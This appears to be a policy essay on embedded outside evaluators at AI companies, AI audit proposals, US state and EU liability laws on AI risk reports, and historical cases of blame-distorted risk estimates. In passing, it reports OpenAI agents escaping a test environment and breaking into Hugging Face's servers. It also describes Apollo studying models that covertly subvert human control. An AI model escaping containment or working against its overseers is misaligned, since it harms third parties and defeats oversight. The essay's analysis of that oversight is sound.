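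Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms on which an outside assessor works. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. It can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

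Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a longer assignment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will check whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

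METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

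| Arrangement | What the assessor can see | What the company can keep out of print | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, early 2026 | Unredacted risk documents, answers to questions | The whole review | One document at a time |
| METR's four-company report | Top internal models, raw reasoning, non-public facts | Its own non-public information, or all of it by leaving | One-month window |
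| METR at Anthropic from October 2026 | Employee-like access | Certain sensitive information | Ongoing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, unconfirmed staff remarks | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Non-public information, results on internal-only models | Six weeks |

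The rule on internal-only models may be the most restrictive of these terms. Transluce can test such models but can publish results only for released ones. If it found that a released model behaved well and an internal one was deceptive, it could publish only the first finding. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee would therefore know of the problem, but people at Thiokol and NASA knew about the O-rings and the shuttle still flew.

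Many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them. He thinks they may satisfy a weaker pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators but did not promise employee-level access, as Altman had. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

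### What employees can tell an assessor

An embedded assessor can ask engineers about matters that no document covers. Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also turns a casual remark into an official company statement, which lawyers could quote after an accident. A company worried about blame would have reason to refuse to attest to the most damaging remarks, even those it believed. Apollo has the right to report the refusal, which would warn readers that something was missing but not tell them what it was.

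The announcement came six weeks after The Wall Street Journal reported, on October 1, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company did not say what the information was.

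The researchers published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

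OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Neither side has published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used the rule as a pretext, and both could be partly true. OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor in November, which is evidence that it did not want to keep METR out, but a company can welcome an assessor and still want tight control over what its own employees say.

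Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made speaking openly seem riskier to other employees. Suppose an engineer places a value of 2 units on telling an assessor about a problem and would lose 500 by being fired. Speaking up is worthwhile only if the chance of being fired for it is below 0.4% (2 / 500). An engineer who used to put that chance at 0.1%, and puts it at 1% after seeing colleagues dismissed, will now stay silent. The three researchers said they feared this effect, but they had an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff became less open.

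If OpenAI is right that the three people ignored established procedures, staff who follow those procedures have less to fear, but they can be sure of that only if they know exactly what they may share. OpenAI also needs to be able to punish real leaks, since a company that cannot protect its secrets will probably share fewer of them with assessors. A written list of permitted topics, agreed with the assessor beforehand, would protect both the secrets and the employees.

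### Depending on a company for access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to recuse itself.

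Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning, which answers part of the charge. The comparison with accountants is also less damaging than it sounds, because the Gujarat auditors and Arthur Andersen failed despite working under professional rules. But Gyges is right about the assessors' authority. A bank cannot expel its regulator's examiners because it dislikes their findings. Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily and could withdraw it, and OpenAI could decline to renew a six-week pilot.

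An assessor that refuses payment still has this dependence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, only computing power, equipment and temporary workspace, but it needs OpenAI's agreement to carry out the larger assessment planned for 2027. If an assessor believes that a harsh finding adds a 10% chance of losing access, and values that access at 100 units, the expected loss from the finding is 10 units.

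Having more assessors to choose from might reduce the problem for the public but increase it for each assessor, because a company could more easily replace a strict one. Few organizations now have the necessary skills. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies. Apollo has previously done joint research with OpenAI, which gives it valuable knowledge of the company's models but also a relationship to protect. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, in addition to access.

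New funding may help enlarge the field of outside assessors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture, so the company being assessed is paying its assessor. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may have its own reasons to hope for favorable results. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also wrote that embedded evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models. This matters for blame because a company could otherwise cite the assessors' presence as a defense after an accident.

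Access also achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release.

### A proposal for AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more formal system before any of these arrangements began. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of the developer's practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public.

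Since audits differ in depth, the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most capable AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. It is their near-term goal for the leading companies.
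- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic since October has features of AAL-2, while Transluce's narrow pilot is closer to AAL-1. A low level is acceptable if readers know about it. But people who hear "independent assessment" may assume that the assessor could have detected a lie. Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet guarantee that.

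Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions fail. This is stricter than the approval at Brumadinho, where the auditor attached conditions but the declaration stayed in force whether or not Vale met them. Automatic expiry works only if someone monitors the conditions, and they propose continuous automated checks for the parts of a system that change fastest.

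To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. These measures still leave the company some influence over who audits it, whereas in Gujarat the researchers assigned auditors at random.

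The proposal also includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit could check auditors' work by repeating their tests rather than waiting for a catastrophe to reveal their mistakes, because a company can store an exact copy of an AI model and let another team run the same test months later.

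The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence from a system like this. They still recommend strict controls on auditors, though contributors do not necessarily agree with everything in the paper. The plan would also discourage companies from dismissing their assessors, which they can now do easily. If governments bought AI only from audited developers, as Brundage and colleagues propose, a company that ended its audits would lose those sales.

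## Laws that attach legal consequences to AI risk documents

The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under private agreements that the companies could end. Governments have started to require AI risk documents by law, and several US states have considered giving developers legal protection in exchange for outside certification. All of these laws face the same difficulty, because a company that writes down a risk and then accepts it creates evidence that an injured person can use against it in court.

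Carmakers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, over severe burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The economist Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's own explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes (*Corporate Risk Analysis*, 2000).

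### How mock jurors treated companies that had analyzed a risk

Viscusi tested this reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service, who each considered a car accident and decided whether the company should pay punitive damages. The versions of the case differed in whether the company had analyzed the risk beforehand and in the kind of analysis it had done. Even a sound cost-benefit analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and weighing risk against cost made them more frequent. According to *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the penalty also rose when a company followed the methods of government agencies and put a higher value on a human life. The company's figure seems to have served as an anchor, a starting point that pulled the awards upward.

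Suppose, using invented numbers, that a design change would cost $50 million and prevent four deaths. A company that values a life at $3 million rejects the change because the benefit is only $12 million. A company that values a life at $10 million also rejects it, because the benefit is $40 million. The second company is more careful, since it would have spent up to $40 million to prevent the four deaths, but jurors who anchor on the value it placed on a life would perversely punish it more. A company that never did the calculation gives jurors no figure to anchor on. A lawyer who advised an AI developer on this basis would prefer a risk rating of "very low" to a range of probabilities.

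MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the experiments' result was unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, when the public learned that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change on cost-benefit grounds. If jurors object to trading lives for money, they are angry at the decision, and the document matters as proof of that decision. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argued that Viscusi and others had made errors and overreached in a book of related experiments. Participants in the experiments also judged a short scenario individually, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate.

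In later experiments that Viscusi (2002) reported in *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. In a comparison that Viscusi describes in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to think that the only acceptable risk is zero.

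There is also a good argument that documentation lowers liability. California law generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and a company that tested its product and followed a recognized standard can use its records to show it was careful. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed special protection for AI developers, wrote that courts can already consider whether a company complied with industry standards. Their letter is quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI certification.

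Both arguments can be right, because records help a company that found a danger and reduced it but are most damaging to a company that found a danger and accepted it. Every honest risk report has to describe some danger that the company accepted.

### False statements under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. According to Tech Policy Press, they send assessments of the risk from models used inside the company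 to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public does not see these assessments.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how the developer manages it. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief with no basis is not enough. A developer whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong has not broken this rule, even after a catastrophe. The law therefore punishes misreporting rather than bad luck, which gives an honest author less reason to distort the estimate.

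The rule is easiest to enforce against the most informative reports. Suppose a developer's staff privately put a risk at 1%. Internal emails could show that a reported figure of 1 in 10,000 was false, but if the report says "very low", the company can argue that 1% is very low. The maximum penalty is also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives it as $1 million, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that qualifies as large.

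Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. A commitment to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to stop training when a model reaches a stated test score. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the state's attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An auditor might have criticized vague commitments, but lawmakers removed the requirement before they passed the bill.

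### Model reports in the European Union

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more of the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Before a signatory puts one of the most capable models on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a model report. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

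Like a safety case, the European report has to justify the decision to release the model, and it commits the author to reasons that somebody can check later. A California summary can list tests and results without this justification.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter while qualified evaluators are scarce.

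The AI Office receives the full report. The public gets a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Confidentiality may make authors more candid, since they have less to fear from critics and future plaintiffs, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether they were candid.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches of the Act, and for misleading answers to its requests for information. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, but the Commission considers a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing the code does not give a developer immunity from claims by people its model injures.

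### Private verifiers and California's SB 813

Several states have considered having private bodies certify AI systems under state supervision. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organizations. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813 and promotes the idea elsewhere, argues that experts can keep up with the technology while a statute would freeze a single test into law, as ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports. Developers would choose whether to take part, so the bills had to offer them something. The main inducement was protection in lawsuits, and its strength has varied a great deal:

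| Bill | Effect of certification in a lawsuit | How an injured person could still win |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A defense to liability | Prove intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care | Present evidence that contradicts the presumption |
| SB 813, as signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence | Prove the case in the ordinary way |
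| Ohio's HB 628, as introduced | Court presumes there is no liability | Prove listed misconduct, and that it caused the injury, to a high standard |

The March 2025 text would have created a full liability shield for any model or application certified by a private body, provided the certificate was valid when the injury happened. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also expected companies to avoid checking certified systems for dangers, because a company that knew of a danger might appear to have caused the harm intentionally.

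The shield could weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Suppose a developer would owe 1,000 units after an accident, and a precaution costing 6 units would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves 10 units in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If a certificate removes 80% of the expected damages, the precaution saves only 2 units and the developer skips it. A verifier could prevent this by making the precaution a condition of the certificate. Academics and civil society experts who wrote in favor of the bill expected independent experts to set strong standards and developers to follow them.

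The committee doubted that verifiers would be so strict, since they could lower their standards to compete for clients. A verifier that certified a dangerous product risked losing its state designation but faced no other penalty under the bill. The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a verifier itself. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning, and TechNet, a technology trade association, thought the plan left out industry's expertise.

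The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a weaker presumption of due care, and the committee then approved the bill 10 to 0. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version. By January 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final version of the bill dropped the commission too.

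Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 into law on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a voluntary and flexible framework. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how organizations can qualify as verifiers. No developer has to hire one. CIO Dive reports that on the same day Newsom signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

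Very little of the legal protection remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Under this clause, a developer can point to a favorable audit, and the injured person can show that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored its warnings. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Courts could probably have considered such audits anyway, so the clause may change few verdicts.

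The verifier can lose its designation for misrepresentations in its reports, conflicts of interest or poor records. It controls these failures, and the state can act on them before anyone gets hurt. But the developer may still choose and pay its verifier, provided the payment does not depend on the result. This condition prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but the developer can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year, which was the pressure auditors faced in Gujarat.

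### Ohio, Connecticut and Virginia

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, keeps strong protection from liability. The state's attorney general would license verifiers for particular risks. If a licensed verifier had approved a system for a risk and that risk then caused an injury, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence to overcome the presumption, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". A court that thought it 65% likely that a developer had hidden a known flaw and so caused the injury would normally find against the developer, but under the Ohio bill it would probably have to find for the developer.

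The bill's list of conduct that defeats the presumption includes reckless behavior, deceiving the verifier, breaking a condition of the approval, failing to carry out required repairs and failing to report newly identified risks. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so a developer that negligently overlooked a danger would keep its protection as long as it had told the verifier everything it knew and done what the verifier required.

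This arrangement has an advantage over the March 2025 version of SB 813, because a developer that hides bad news loses the shield. But it also gives the developer less reason to look for bad news, since a risk that nobody has identified does not have to be reported. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to include ongoing monitoring in their plans. The effect of that requirement would depend largely on how thorough the monitoring was and on the verifier, whose income comes from the companies it monitors.

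The attorney general must revoke a verifier's license if a system it approved causes a material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general may first allow the verifier to fix the problem. Suppose a verifier approves 50 systems and each has an independent 1% chance of causing such a harm. There is a 39% chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), even if every approval was sensible. The verifier might therefore turn away risky clients, which could be good for the public. It might also define the risks it covers as narrowly as possible, or resist admitting that a system it approved caused a harm. A narrow definition would at least reduce the developer's legal protection, since the presumption covers only the risks that the verifier assessed.

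TechNet still described the Ohio bill as a proposal in mid-2026, when it warned California lawmakers that states were developing incompatible standards. One state's verifier could require a company to follow a practice that another's discourages.

Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to create a smaller pilot program. According to Fathom, the state's consumer protection department would approve up to five verifiers, and developers that passed would gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. That phrase suggests weaker protection than immunity, but how much weaker depends on how much weight courts give the certificate. Researchers at the University of Connecticut are to evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Virginia's governor signed a law that directs a state commission to study independent verification but creates no penalties or legal protections.

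### Audits without immunity in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers had two very different bills before them in 2026. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage, if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It would not need outside certification, and high-level summaries would be enough.

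A developer with a similar protocol could also meet the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules in the EU's code of practice. That commitment could then have shielded the developer from liability in Illinois, even though it gives no immunity from injured people's claims in Europe. The bill would have protected developers from paying for the largest accidents, where a careless risk estimate can harm the public most.

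OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description overstates the protection, since reckless developers would have stayed liable. However, recklessness is much harder to prove than carelessness.

Both companies supported SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law makes Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The lead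 auditor signs the report to certify the results, but no company officer has to personally certify the risk assessment.

The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the relevant section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer could comply fully and still run a very dangerous system, a weakness that Haddon-Cave also found in audits of military safety cases. But the section also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same good-faith exception as in California, so a conscientious auditor will have to ask whether the company's published ratings match what its staff believe.

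The act fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek these fines. It sets no fine for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws might apply. It also leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a clean audit gives no immunity. A developer could still show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, but this would offer at most weak protection.

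The law protects safety staff who warn about serious dangers, but only if they report to the state, to federal authorities, or to colleagues with authority over them or over the problem. It does not list outside assessors or auditors. An engineer with doubts about a risk report would therefore have clearer protection for calling the attorney general than for answering an auditor's question candidly.

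Developers will still choose their own auditors, and Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because safety researchers often lack auditing experience and auditors lack knowledge of AI. A developer must publish its auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If an auditor raises objections and the developer replaces it before the report is finished, there is no report to publish, and the act does not require the developer to disclose the change. An AI developer in Illinois could replace auditors who object, as Vale did at Brumadinho, without the public finding out.

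## What the cases share and where they differ

The AI laws in California, Illinois and Europe are based on the assumption that legal consequences change what people write about risk. The earlier cases can test part of that assumption, because they show how often people estimated a risk as low because they feared blame. In the table, a wrong "safe" means approving something that later fails, and a wrong "unsafe" means holding back something that would have been fine.

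| Case | Who made the estimate | Who signed | Who would pay for a wrong "safe" | Who would pay for a wrong "unsafe" | Where the distortion entered | Could anyone check it against reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | NASA managers; Thiokol's engineers and managers | A Thiokol vice president | Thiokol and NASA's booster managers | Thiokol, by annoying its main customer | Burden of proof; a figure with no derivation | Partly: the seals came back after each flight, but 24 flights could not settle the risk |
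| Nimrod | BAE, then the ministry's project team | The project team, with QinetiQ's approval | Individuals at all three | The project team, in extra work and cost | An unfinished hazard, later rated "improbable" | Not before the fire |
| Brumadinho | Engineering firms and Vale | TÜV SÜD and Vale | Both companies and their staff | The auditor, in lost contracts | The minimum safety factor (alleged); the conditions | Only through samples and instruments |
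| German banks | The banks' own models | Supervisors approved the models | Hardly anyone, for a single default | The bank, in extra capital | Estimates for new loans | Yes, against thousands of defaults |
| Gujarat | Auditors | The same auditors | The auditor on paper, rarely in practice | The auditor, in lost clients | Readings placed just below the limit | Yes, by measuring again |
| Anthropic | Company staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company and its leaders | The company, in delay and expensive safeguards | Survey design; undefined ratings | Outsiders could test the model's abilities, but not the chance of a catastrophe |

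Wrongly calling something unsafe usually lost someone money or favor at once, but wrongly calling it safe hurt them only if an accident or an inspection followed, which might take decades. People who were right to say "unsafe" could seldom prove it, because if a shuttle launch was called off, for example, no one could see whether the shuttle would have exploded.

Losing a client for refusing to sign is also a kind of punishment, so blame and financial pressure overlap. Here, "blame" means punishment for harm that has already happened, and lost contracts, delays and extra capital count as financial pressure.

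### How much blame explains

The evidence that money distorted the estimates is strongest in the two cases where researchers could count outcomes. Among the German banks, those shortest of capital gave the lowest default estimates, which suggests a financial motive. Honest optimism may explain part of the underestimate, but fear of blame explains almost none of it. Auditors in Gujarat could lose clients by reporting honestly and had little reason to expect punishment for misreporting. Some of the readings they reported were never taken, which honest error can't explain. Misreporting decreased under the experiment's new rules, probably in part because auditors feared that a back-check would expose them, so threatening to punish misreporting can make estimates more honest.

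Shared habits of thought explain more about Challenger and the Nimrod. NASA's booster team came to accept damaged seals over several years, and the Nimrod's reviewers assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe. Honest mistakes contributed too, such as leaving the undamaged flights out of the temperature comparison. Money mattered in both cases, most visibly when Thiokol's managers gave way to NASA, their customer. The clearest remark about blame in the Challenger record was part of McDonald's argument for delaying the launch.

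Fear of blame is most plausible as an explanation at Brumadinho, but even there it explains the wording of the approval better than the decision to approve. The motive for the alleged change to the minimum remains unknown because Vale's settlement did not resolve the question of intent.

The motive behind Anthropic's ratings is also unknown, and no published evidence shows that fear of blame lowered a rating. The company had a commercial reason to stay below its threshold. Its staff had much the same information, some of them misread the survey, and it is hard to blame anyone for a rating given in words.

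Fear of blame was therefore not the best-supported cause of a low estimate in any of the six cases. It may have mattered more than this suggests, because people don't record a wish to avoid an inquiry the way banks record their capital. To isolate its effect, researchers would need a case in which the threat of punishment changed while the financial stakes stayed much the same, and Italy came closer to that after an earthquake.

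### The L'Aquila trial

Early in 2009, a series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy. After a stronger tremor on March 30, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of the government's expert commission on major risks. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, the experts reportedly concluded that such a series did not make a major earthquake more likely and that nobody needed to act. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

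Prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers and the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, with manslaughter. The charges covered 29 of the deaths, according to Eos. The prosecution argued that official reassurance had led people to stay indoors when they would otherwise have followed the local custom of leaving their houses. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested.

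On November 10, 2014, an appeal court cleared the six experts and gave De Bernardinis a suspended two-year sentence (Mackinnon, 2014). It acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13 (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on November 20, 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by INGV, the national seismology institute, where two of the accused had worked. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

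The appeal court treated the scientists' analysis and the public reassurance differently. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the analysis was technically correct and that it was De Bernardinis who had played down the risk in public. The trial judge had found that all seven took part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso. If the judge was right, a wish to manage the public's reaction explains the reassurance better than fear of blame.

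The convictions made it far more dangerous for experts to wrongly call a situation safe, and some officials thought warnings increased as a result. On January 31, 2013, a mayor in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany evacuated a town center after a week of tremors. Nearby councils advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters, and no major earthquake came. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, Bertolaso's successor, Franco Gabrielli, called this alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said scientists were "protecting themselves" and, if a risk lay between zero and 40%, would now report 40% even if they thought it was closer to zero.

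Maffini was describing other people's motives, and her department had to deal with the false alarms. Stefano Gresta, the president of the seismology institute, agreed that the convictions had a big impact, but also thought officials had passed the forecast on badly that night. The BBC traced the escalation to a single council tweet. But Gabrielli's explanation fits the BBC's report that local residents and authorities had never panicked like this before, even though a magnitude 6.5 earthquake had struck the area in 1920.

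The only figures on Italian warnings concern weather and an earlier case. In 2006, a flood in the southern town of Vibo Valentia killed four people. Ten people faced charges, including a Civil Protection director accused of failing to issue an alert, but the case against them collapsed after experts showed that the forecasting models had missed the storm. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011), in *The legal status of Uncertainty*, compared the alerts issued across Italy with the number of very heavy rainfalls:

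| Year | Alerts | Very heavy rainfalls | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

Alerts more than doubled while heavy rainfalls rose by about a third, and Altamura and colleagues attribute the difference to fear of prosecution. The yearly figures fit this explanation less well. Officials issued slightly fewer alerts in 2007 than in 2006, and the share of false ones jumped because there was less heavy rain. The alert system dated only from September 2005, so officials may still have been learning to use it. The percentages of false alerts also seem to come from subtracting rainfalls from alerts, which works only if every heavy rainfall had exactly one alert, and the one in Vibo Valentia had none. Altamura and colleagues acknowledge that four years of data are not robust.

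*The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) repeats these figures, so it is not independent evidence of the increase. It also describes how officials protected themselves by issuing an alert whenever rainfall crossed a set threshold, instead of judging each case. They had reason to worry, because in 2013 a court sentenced the mayor of Sarno, another southern town, to five years in prison for not ordering an evacuation before deadly landslides in 1998.

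Experts can also protect themselves by saying nothing. The conference proceedings *Atti del 32° Convegno Nazionale* (2013) describe a June 2013 survey of 379 Italian researchers in two groups. In one group, 82% thought the L'Aquila ruling had made scientists less available to advise institutions, and in the other, 93% did. In *Italian Geologist Reflects on Tragedy of 2009 Earthquake*, an interview by Pasotti (2014), the geologist Gianluca Valensise said that many scientists now "tend to share critical information only among themselves". These are opinions from a profession that had just seen colleagues convicted, and nobody counted how often its members refused to give advice.

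The Italian evidence is thin, but it makes plausible the idea that blame can raise risk estimates as well as lower them. Issuing more warnings does not necessarily make them more useful. If one series of tremors in 500 came before a major earthquake (an invented figure), an official who ordered an evacuation every time would be wrong 499 times out of 500, and residents would probably stop listening.

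### Accident research applied to AI companies

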